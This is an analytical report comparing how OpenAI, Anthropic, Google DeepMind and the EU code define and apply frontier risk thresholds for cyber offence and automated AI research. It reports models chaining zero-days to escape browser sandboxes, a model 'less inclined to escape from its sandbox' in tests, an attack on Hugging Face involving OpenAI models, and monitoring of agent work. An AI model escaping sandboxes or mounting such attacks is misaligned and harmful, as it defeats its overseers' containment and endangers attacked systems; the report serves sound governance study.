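### What Anthropic has published on the Mythos models

The strongest public evidence about Anthropic's models dates from April 2026, when the company introduced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that the model could, when asked, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. In one case it combined four browser vulnerabilities and escaped the sandbox, which is meant to keep a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. Anthropic also said that employees with no formal security training requested an exploit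 in the evening and had a working one by the next morning.

However, the Mythos Preview system card reports that in one test, the model found no novel exploit in a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches. The model could evidently break some well-defended software, but not reliably.

Later statements are less vivid and mostly relative. In November, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 was better at discovering vulnerabilities and less inclined to escape from its sandbox in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). The second finding concerns the model's behaviour and doesn't imply that Mythos 5.2 is less able to escape.

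Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in its *System card*, but Anthropic saw "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". If "novel offensive capabilities" meant zero-day exploits, this finding would place Opus 5.5, and probably Mythos 5.1, below OpenAI's Critical threshold.

That reading is hard to reconcile with the April report, because Mythos Preview was already developing zero-day exploits. Anthropic more likely means new kinds of attack. A zero-day exploit can use a well-known technique on a previously unnoticed flaw, so a model could meet OpenAI's exploit route without inventing a new method. The sentence is more relevant to OpenAI's attack route, which requires novel strategies.

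### How OpenAI went from High to Critical

OpenAI began preparing for High before it had a model at that level. In December 2025 it was planning and testing "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. Scores on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model breaks into practice systems to find hidden text, had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Fouad Matin of OpenAI attributed the concern mainly to the models' growing ability to work for long periods, though he thought defenders would easily catch the brute-force attacks this made possible.

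In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High. It later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive variant for defenders, answered 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work in testing, compared with 1.5% for Sol. GPT-5.6-Cyber still reached only High, which is some reassurance that Sol's refusals weren't hiding Critical capability.

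On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It based this statement on test results from the previous few days and the views of experts. The verdict of 1 September had no such hedge, which makes it a stronger claim than Astra's precautionary High rating in biology.

OpenAI retired the two automated tests it had used to assess High, including the capture-the-flag exercise, because models now did too well on them. It replaced them with harder tests, including an internal one with 22 challenges based on the kind of software OpenAI uses to contain its own models. Astra broke 10 of the 22 targets and Sol broke one. All but one of the vulnerabilities were previously unknown. The system card gives indicative thresholds for biology but not for the cyber tests, so no score on the cyber tests counts as a pass.

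The most direct evidence came from tests that OpenAI's security experts supervised. They gave Astra widely used, hardened software, including a browser and the core of an operating system, along with its source code and standard research tools. Astra could also use the web and divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself. The experts monitored safety and checked the results but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Human researchers ordinarily do both, so the restriction made this a fairly close test of the condition "without human intervention."

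In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to find several unknown vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then discovered that the test version lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating system test, it needed no more than 12 hours to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

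### How well the evidence supports the verdict

These results fit the exploit route well because they show a model finding new flaws in well-defended software and turning them into working attacks with almost no human help. OpenAI's summary of the verdict is also close to this route's wording, although OpenAI adds that Astra needs "the right tools and access".

The requirement for "many" targets is harder to meet, because a browser and an operating system are important but are only two. In broader tests by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra's successes included zero-day attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases.

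The best reason for doubt also comes from Irregular, which saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target and found that Astra solved none of the seven most difficult challenges. OpenAI's experts reached a different result with the browser and the operating system. Their targets may have been easier, or Astra may have done better with more time and help from its copies. Astra also had access to the public internet in OpenAI's tests but not in Irregular's. OpenAI withheld product names and configurations because some of the systems may still be unpatched. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking how well defended the targets were.

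The evidence for the attack route was weaker when OpenAI gave its verdict. In Irregular's tests of long attacks, Astra completed nine of ten scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. It succeeded only 52% of the time on challenges that required it to evade detection, which matters a great deal against an organisation that monitors its network. Stronger evidence came in December, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it.

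OpenAI's verdict is therefore reasonable, but it depends on how one interprets "many" and "hardened". A stricter reader could have waited for success against Irregular's hardest targets before reaching it. The framework treats the two routes as alternatives, so OpenAI did not need to show that Astra met both.

### What Google DeepMind has reported

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and then Gemini 3 Pro reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyber uplift level 1, but the company concluded that neither had reached the critical capability level (CCL) itself.

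Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a cybersecurity chapter with threat models, an assessment against the CCL and independent external tests. The report also describes the Fairwind Program, which gives trusted users special access. Later in October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and offered it first to vetted defenders through the same programme. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reported Google's claim that Carbon beat rival models on vulnerability benchmarks.

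Carbon's restricted release is not evidence that it reached the CCL, because developers also restrict models that are below their highest thresholds. OpenAI, for example, restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber to defenders although the model was only at High. Benchmark scores cannot replace the CCL assessment either, because the CCL depends on the expected harm from attacks, not on how many practice vulnerabilities a model can exploit.

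### Applying each definition to the other developers' evidence

The table applies OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's definitions to four models. It leaves out Anthropic's policy, which has no cyber definition. Entries marked "verdict" are the developer's own conclusions, and the rest are inferences from the evidence above.

| Model | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google DeepMind: cyber uplift level 1 |
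|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes (verdict) | No (verdict) | Uncertain |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes, since it is above High | Yes (verdict) | Almost certainly |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Almost certainly | Plausible | Probably |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Uncertain | Very unlikely | No, alert threshold only (verdict) |

Astra is the easiest case. OpenAI considered scenarios including a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. For each, it assessed whether Astra reduces the skill, time, cost or effort that attackers need. Google DeepMind's definition requires much the same analysis. Astra can produce attacks on hardened browsers and operating systems within two days, so the expected harm from a version without safeguards would very likely be severe.

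Mythos Preview almost certainly meets the definition of High, because Anthropic described it finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities with little human help. It probably meets Google DeepMind's definition too, because the employees without security training obtained exploits that would normally require a specialist. But they worked at Anthropic, which is full of capable engineers, and an exploit is only one part of a damaging attack.

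It is less clear whether Mythos Preview met OpenAI's definition of Critical. Anthropic's claim about every major operating system and browser covers more targets than OpenAI's two expert-led tests, and the browser attack resembles Astra's. But Mythos Preview failed against the fully patched sandbox, and Anthropic was not trying to show that the model met OpenAI's definition. OpenAI's experts also followed a rule against helping the model, and it isn't clear that Anthropic's staff always did the same.

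Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 are newer, so the case for treating them as Critical is probably stronger. The evidence is mostly that each model matches or improves on an earlier one in Anthropic's tests. These comparisons can rank Anthropic's models, but they don't establish how many hardened systems any of them could break.

Gemini 3 Pro is the hardest to place on OpenAI's scale. A model below cyber uplift level 1 could still be High if it automated many attacks that each did modest damage. Gemini 3 Pro is very unlikely to have been Critical, because a model that can break many hardened systems alone would add a lot of expected harm. Gemini 4 Carbon is likely High because of its leading results in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but we can't conclude that it is Critical without evidence of attacks on hardened systems in actual use.

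### Was Astra the first model with this capability?

OpenAI described Astra as "the first model we are designating at this level", referring to its Critical threshold for cyber capability. Astra may not have been the first model with that capability, because only OpenAI uses this scale and another developer's equally capable model could have existed earlier without the label.

Anthropic reported Mythos Preview's browser and operating system exploits in April, almost five months before OpenAI's verdict on Astra. If OpenAI had applied its definition of Critical to Mythos Preview in April, it might well have said that it could not rule out Critical, as it said about Astra in August. It is uncertain whether OpenAI would have concluded that the model had reached Critical, mainly because of the failure in the patched sandbox.

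Astra may not have been the first model inside OpenAI with Critical capability. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release at Critical, and that OpenAI has since deactivated the unnamed model that played a key part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack alone doesn't show that the unnamed model had Critical capability, because Hugging Face's systems may not have been hardened to the standard OpenAI has in mind. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and is rated only High. But OpenAI's statements about Astra don't rule out that the unnamed model was as capable as Astra.

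A fair test would give Mythos Preview, the deactivated model and Astra the same versions of the same hardened software, the same tools and time, and no expert advice. It would have to use versions from before April and exclude from scoring any flaws that have since become public. Without such a test, we can reasonably say that Astra was the first model a developer publicly declared Critical, and that Mythos Preview may have had much of the same capability earlier.

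### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI gave the successor the same cyber rating. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, concludes that both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol meet the Critical threshold, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI describes them as its most capable released models for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs in AISI's simulated network.

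The Sol rating is the more surprising of the two, because GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High in August and a model with the same family name was rated Critical by November. Three released models are now rated Critical. OpenAI's scale has no higher level, so if the next model is much better at breaking into hardened systems, it will get the same cyber rating.

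## Do the thresholds for automated AI research describe the same capability?

The thresholds for automated AI research describe different capabilities, and some of them don't describe a model's capability at all. OpenAI's High threshold concerns how much a model helps a company's existing researchers. OpenAI's Critical threshold, Anthropic's single threshold and Google DeepMind's two levels concern models that replace researchers or make AI progress much faster. In August 2026, Anthropic found that its models did not meet its threshold, and in November OpenAI rated a model High. Equally capable models could have received these different results, because High is much easier to reach than Anthropic's threshold.

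All three companies worry that a model that speeds up AI research could bring other dangerous abilities before people can prepare for them.

### What the definitions require

The companies define the danger by the work a model could take over, by the speed of AI progress, or by both.

| Threshold | Work the model could do | Speed of progress | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | As useful as a strong mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | No requirement | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
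| OpenAI: Critical | A "superhuman research-scientist agent", or the speed in the next column | A new generation of model in one-fifth of the time, for several months | Progress in 2024 |
| Anthropic | All the work of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost, or the speed in the next column | Twice the rate, plausibly because of automation | The expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without significant AI help |
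| Google DeepMind: acceleration level 1 | No requirement | Substantially faster, after the model's use in AI development | Historical rates |
| Google DeepMind: automation level 1 | All the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | No requirement | Cost of the existing team |

OpenAI's High threshold is probably the easiest to reach, because people can still choose the research questions and judge the results. Its consequences are also the mildest. A model rated High in this category must have stronger security controls, but OpenAI doesn't have to halt development as it would for a Critical rating.

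Anthropic and Google DeepMind define full automation similarly but differ on cost. A model that did all the research at three times the cost of the staff would meet Anthropic's definition but not Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's "superhuman research-scientist agent" is harder to compare with these definitions. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, objects that models already outperform people at some narrow tasks and that OpenAI gives no criterion for when this becomes superhuman research. The objection is fair, because a model might design experiments better than any scientist and still be poor at deciding which ones are worth running.

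The required speeds are further apart. Google DeepMind gives no figure, Anthropic requires a doubling, and OpenAI requires a fivefold increase. OpenAI's example is achieving in four weeks an improvement like the one from o1 to o3, which implies that such an improvement would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

### Anthropic's example of doubled progress

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an "effective scaleup", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a developer triples its computing power in a normal year and improves its algorithms enough to get three times as much from each unit of that power, the effective scaleup is 3 × 3, or 9-fold. Over two normal years, it is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one, so the yearly scaleup has to rise from 9-fold to about 81-fold, not 18-fold.

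Automated researchers can't quickly build more chips, so suppose that computing power still only triples in the year. For overall progress to double, algorithms would then have to improve 27-fold instead of 3-fold, since 3 × 27 is 81. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one, because 27 is 3 × 3 × 3.

Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so twice as many good ideas may not lead to twice as many results.

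With the same starting figures, OpenAI's fivefold speed would mean five normal years of progress in one, or an effective scaleup of about 59,000-fold. OpenAI doesn't use this measure, and its baseline is progress in 2024, so the 59,000 figure only illustrates the size of the gap. A company could be well past Anthropic's threshold and still far from the speed OpenAI calls Critical.

### Why no benchmark can settle the question

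An 81-fold increase in a year measures a company's progress rather than a model's skill. Two companies could have the same model, with the same benchmark scores, and reach 81-fold in different ways. One triples its computing power and uses the model to improve its algorithms 27-fold. The other buys 27 times as much computing power, and its algorithms improve 3-fold as usual. Only the first could meet Anthropic's threshold, because Anthropic also requires that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling.

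A company's progress can also slow without its models becoming less capable. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A long enough pause could keep a company below a speed threshold that the same models would otherwise have helped it reach.

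Google DeepMind expects any acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". Its acceleration level applies only to a model that "has been used" to speed up AI development. A newly finished model therefore can't have reached this level, however good it is at research. Anthropic avoids this problem by counting expected as well as observed progress, but its verdict may then depend on a forecast.

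Developers can observe AI research more directly than biological misuse, because they can watch their own researchers use their models but can't watch a terrorist do so. Google DeepMind doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into automating AI research than it does, so it may count its own progress as evidence. But it is hard to estimate how fast the company would have moved without AI, because there is no otherwise identical company working without the models to compare it with.

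Benchmarks can still rule out full automation, because a model that fails at routine research tasks can't replace a research staff. But once a model succeeds at nearly all of these tasks, benchmarks no longer show how close it is to replacing the staff.

### OpenAI's verdicts

OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra was below High in September 2026 came with five tests, all based on tasks from AI development:

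- **Research debugging:** find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days.
- **KernelGen 1P:** write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware.
- **NanoGPT:** shorten the training of a small language model on one chip.
- **PostTrainBench Lite:** improve an existing open model within five hours.
- **MLE-Bench Revised:** solve 72 problems, mostly from public machine learning competitions.

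Astra scored 78.05% on research debugging, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI reported that this was a clear improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol but below the indicative threshold for High. Astra also beat Sol on NanoGPT, where the score is the share of training time saved. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the starting version. OpenAI cautioned that success on such a small model doesn't demonstrate the ability to design and run training at the scale of its largest models.

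The verdict that Astra is below High is defensible, but Astra looks close to the threshold. An engineer who could fix almost four-fifths of these bugs would be a valuable assistant, and High requires a good assistant rather than an independent scientist. Three days after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Astra could be below High only if such an intern is still meaningfully less capable than a strong mid-career engineer.

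Outsiders had little opportunity to check OpenAI's findings on self-improvement. According to the critique of OpenAI's threshold, the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, listed an external evaluator for every tracked category except self-improvement. For Astra, OpenAI likewise reported outside results in biology and cybersecurity but none in self-improvement.

OpenAI's verdict changed within eleven weeks. According to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI determined on 17 November that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold and that GPT-6.2 Sol does not. The two models have the same ratings in biology and cybersecurity, so self-improvement is the only category in which they differ. OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model at this level that it was "deploying externally", which leaves open whether an internal model reached it earlier. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for acknowledging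 that the model had crossed the threshold, but doubted that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when they mattered most.

### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's findings

Anthropic published its most recent finding in a Risk Report on 14 August 2026. It concluded that its models did not meet the threshold for automated research and rated the overall risk as low, according to an article carried by the trading platform Webull. In the report, Anthropic also disclosed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

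The evidence was mostly about Anthropic's own work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Claude writes a large majority of the code merged into the company's production codebases. Anthropic believes that this makes its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It is less confident in this conclusion than before because its clearest tests no longer register improvements.

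Anthropic may be further from its threshold than "not yet twice as fast" suggests, because the estimate is of the speed of research work and the threshold is defined by the rate of AI progress. By Anthropic's own reasoning, research work could double in speed before AI progress does. However, the estimate depends on a guess about how fast the staff would work without Claude, and it predates Claude Mythos 5.2.

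Outside review of the company's reasoning suits this kind of threshold better than another benchmark. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February. It published its original review with an updated version that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to demand an outside review of the August report but had not used it, according to The Next Web.

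Anthropic's models may well have been High on OpenAI's scale by August, because they wrote most of Anthropic's code and significantly sped up its research, which is roughly the effect of giving every researcher a good engineering assistant. They might also have met Google DeepMind's acceleration level, if the faster research had led to substantially faster AI progress. Neither conclusion would contradict Anthropic's verdict under its own definition.

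It is unclear whether Gemini 4 has reached either of Google DeepMind's two levels. The most useful evidence for the acceleration level would be Google's rate of AI progress before and after its researchers began to rely on the model. For the automation level, it would be a trial in which the model did a whole team's work at a similar cost.

### Why the 46% and 26% estimates cannot be compared

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published estimates of how much research their models do. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, subtitled *The jagged frontier* and released on 18 November 2026, estimated that in October the company's agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August.

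OpenAI's number is the agents' success rate on tasks that researchers gave them. Agents finished 46% of the tasks unaided when the work would have taken a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported a rate of 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

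Anthropic's number is a share of all the work, including work that nobody would give to an agent. Anthropic also counts work that Claude leads while people supervise, whereas OpenAI counts only tasks that agents finish without help. Both companies rely on estimates. OpenAI estimates how long a person would have needed for each task, and Anthropic used ratings from its own models to judge who led the work.

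If agents completed 46% of the tasks they were given, and those tasks made up a tenth of a company's research, the agents would do less than 5% of the research by themselves. If the tasks made up four-fifths of the research, the agents would do about 37%. OpenAI's figure could therefore represent a smaller or larger share of the research than Anthropic's 26%. The success rate could even fall as models improve, if researchers gave them harder tasks.

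Neither percentage measures how much faster research has become. If the 26% of work that Claude led took no human time, and people did the remaining 74% at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people spend time supervising Claude.

OpenAI's figures on agent activity have the same limitation. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that this ratio counts how long agents run, not what they discover. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures because research has many other bottlenecks. In September, people at the company still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue. In November, OpenAI again described humans as "still central to AI development", according to *AI agents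 ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

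## Is a risk level a measurement or a policy decision?

A risk level is a policy decision based partly on measurement. A developer measures what its model can do, but it also chooses where to set the threshold and what to do when the measurement is uncertain. If two developers test their models equally carefully, the less capable model can therefore still end up with the higher risk level.

### How the weaker model can get the higher label

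Suppose there were a common scale from 0 to 100 for some dangerous ability. One company estimates its model A scores 60, plus or minus 10, and has set its threshold at 65. Another estimates its model B scores 70, plus or minus 5, and has set its threshold at 80.

Both companies follow a "cannot rule out" rule, flagging a model unless its whole range of plausible scores is below the company's threshold. Model A is flagged because it could score as high as 70 and its developer's threshold is 65, while Model B is not flagged because it could score 75 at most and its developer's threshold is 80. Yet B is probably the more capable model. The chance of this is about 96% if the margins are 95% ranges and the errors are independent and normally distributed.

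The results change when the companies use other rules or a common threshold:

| Thresholds | Rule for doubt | Model A (60 ± 10) | Model B (70 ± 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 for A, 80 for B | Cannot rule out | Flagged | Not flagged |
| 65 for A, 80 for B | Best estimate | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| 65 for both | Cannot rule out | Flagged | Flagged |
| 65 for both | Best estimate | Not flagged | Flagged |
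| 80 for both | Either | Not flagged | Not flagged |

The models are the same in every row, and B ranks above A in only one. Better testing can also change a label. If A's developer ran more tests and narrowed the margin from 10 points to 4, A's highest plausible score would fall to 64 and A would no longer be flagged, even though it would be no safer.

### When two verdicts can rank two models

A shared threshold isn't enough to rank two models. Suppose both companies used a threshold of 70 and the "cannot rule out" rule. Model A, at 60 ± 10, would just reach the threshold. A model at 66 ± 3 would not, even though its estimated score is higher, because its developer measured it more precisely.

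We can use two developers' verdicts to rank their models only if both verdicts are firm and we know how their thresholds compare. If one developer shows that its model reaches a threshold, and another shows that its model falls short of an equal or lower one, the first model is more capable. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 Pro come close to meeting these conditions in cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's own threshold, which a model at Critical would almost certainly reach. If both companies are right, Astra almost certainly has the stronger cyber capabilities.

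Few pairs of verdicts are this clear. For the others, we would need the estimates themselves, on the same scale and with margins of error, from tests that measured the same ability with similar effort. We could then compare the models directly, without using the verdicts.

### Precautionary designations

A precautionary designation applies the "cannot rule out" rule. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold "even in the absence of direct evidence" that they had done so. It adds that a low score on some tests can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but a high score does not necessarily mean that it has.

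Anthropic had the same difficulty in biology. In February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic had supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

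Developers also choose how much uncertainty to allow for. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold safety buffer in its testing method, but Anthropic removed that figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, but its Preparedness Framework doesn't specify how much to add. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, objects that the tests are meant to establish an upper bound, which requires an explicit buffer. I think this is right, because without a stated margin, readers can't tell how close a model came to the threshold.

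European rules now require a safety margin but leave its size to the developer. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. It requires the margin to allow for tests that underestimate a model, improvements after testing and safeguards that fail. The margin must also be "appropriate", a word that two companies could interpret very differently.

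Precautionary designations can be defended on the grounds that guarding a harmless model inconveniences some users, while releasing a dangerous one without protection could contribute to thousands of deaths. But a critic could object that they let a company put off indefinitely the difficult question of whether its model is dangerous. Anthropic also acknowledged that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case" when it urged the rest of the industry to act.

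Both readings fit OpenAI's record. In cybersecurity, precaution was temporary. OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a firm conclusion about Astra after 25 days. In biology, OpenAI first gave a precautionary High rating in July 2025, and Astra's rating was still precautionary fourteen months later.

### Thresholds that change as models approach them

Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, and three of the revisions changed how it defines a threshold. In April, it revised the threshold for automated AI research, calling the update mostly a clarification but acknowledging "some substantive changes" to the definition. In May, it rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and in July it revised the automated research threshold again.

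Under Anthropic's July revision, AI tools would not cross the threshold if they only made up for a slowdown caused by a chip shortage. If the shortage would have halved the usual speed of AI progress and the tools brought it back to normal, progress would be twice as fast as without the tools, but no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because the slowdown might continue to cancel out the help from AI. It wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next.

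Anthropic resolved the ambiguity in a way that made the threshold harder to reach, five weeks before it reported that its models had not reached it. The change also looks like learning from experience, since nobody can foresee every ambiguous case and the important ones become apparent when models get close. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Under Anthropic's policy, a model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable." The company must then commission an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers the model, so a narrower threshold delays that requirement.

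The July revision probably didn't change the August verdict. Anthropic estimated that its models had not yet made its research twice as fast, so it would have fallen short of the threshold even if the chip shortage case had counted.

The May revision is harder to judge. Whether a model can replace scarce specialists is a more concrete question than how much it helps, and it may better match the real obstacle. But the new wording doesn't cover a model that gives a well-funded group significant help without replacing those specialists, which is roughly how Anthropic described Mythos 5.

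OpenAI's April 2025 revision can be read in the same two ways. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk. It may now release a High model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the change as "stronger requirements". According to the forum critique, OpenAI's earlier approach was indeed flawed, because it relied on testing models with safeguards already added, and users can get around safeguards that work in a simple test. But OpenAI also replaced a maximum level on its own scale with a condition that specifies no level.

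Sometimes a developer keeps a test but reduces the consequences of passing it. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further evaluation. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought these abilities required ASL-3 protections.

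Retiring a test can have a similar effect. OpenAI had good reason to replace its saturated cybersecurity tests, but a model's score could drop from nearly perfect to very low on a much harder test without the model being any safer. Running an older model on the new test helps readers avoid mistaking a lower score for lower risk. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored very low on the new internal test although it was rated High.

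Regulation can also make a developer extend its scale. The EU code requires a developer's risk tiers to include at least one that the model has not reached. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 has three tiers for cyber offence, and the top one is worded almost identically to the Critical threshold. On a plain reading, Astra reached the top tier, so OpenAI would need to add a fourth to comply.

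Under the code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must also publish how and why it has updated its framework. The explanation is useful, but it doesn't establish whether the latest model would have crossed the old threshold. A developer could remove much of the suspicion by reporting one release under both the old wording and the new.

### Incentives for high and low labels

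A developer can save time and money by assigning a model a low risk level. The best evidence is OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026, when it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. It also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its stricter security.

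OpenAI was responding to the attack on Hugging Face as well as to the label, and it did not separate the two causes. But some measures followed directly from Astra's possible Critical rating. From 7 August, OpenAI monitored all of Astra's work with tools, rather than only training and evaluations, and many Astra projects stayed paused until they met the new security standard. Still, OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it first announced that it could not rule out Critical. The label clearly slowed development, but it is less clear how long it delayed the release.

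A risk label should require the most work the first time a developer uses it. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, so most later releases may need few new ones. Once a company has built its biological safeguards, giving another model the same label takes relatively little extra work. This may be one reason OpenAI was willing to rate even its smallest GPT-5.6 model High in biology, although caution would also explain that rating.

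A high risk label can also advertise a model's power. When OpenAI warned in August that Astra might be Critical, it also announced "significant advancements in agentic coding and cybersecurity" in a model that customers could not yet use. Google promoted Gemini 4 Carbon's cyber abilities to defenders. These cases suggest a dangerous ability can be a selling point, but they don't show that a risk label attracts customers or investors. Better evidence would be sales or investment rising more after a high rating than they did for a similarly capable model without one.

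Developers may also have a political reason to announce that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic wanted its thresholds to persuade other companies and governments to act, and found that they had some of this effect, but less than it had hoped. A company that wants regulation therefore has some reason to report that a model is dangerous, and one that opposes regulation has a reason not to.

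### Rules that depend on other developers' models

A developer's obligations can also change because of what another company does.

| Rule | When it applies | What the developer may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: marginal risk | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | May reduce its own safeguards, within limits |
| Anthropic: in the lead | Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Must delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
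| Anthropic: careful competitors | There is strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make strong safety arguments | Must match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
| Anthropic: a better safeguard elsewhere | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |
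| EU code: similarly safe or safer | A model is no riskier than a "safe reference model" | May skip some testing and publication |
| EU code: security exemption | A more capable model is available for anyone to download | Need not follow the code's security commitments for the weaker model |

OpenAI's reasoning for the clause is that strict safeguards on one model achieve less if attackers can use another instead. Before reducing its safeguards, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It may reduce them only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. It must also share information to support that last claim.

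To use the clause, OpenAI would have to decide whether a rival's model is High or Critical on OpenAI's own scale. The rival's label would not be enough, because the thresholds differ, and OpenAI might be unable to test the model without the rival's safeguards. A mistake could lead OpenAI to weaken its own protections in response to a model that was less dangerous than it looked.

Anthropic's competitor commitments mostly have the opposite effect, since they require it to delay or to improve its safeguards. But the first two apply only to highly capable models, and Anthropic concluded in August that its models had not crossed that threshold. Even when it is in the lead, it promises to delay only while it believes the lead is significant. Anthropic can also argue that its own models add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it relies partly on this argument when the industry-wide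 risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule mainly saves a developer from repeating work. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and gives the two smaller models similar safeguards, it has little more to do for them.

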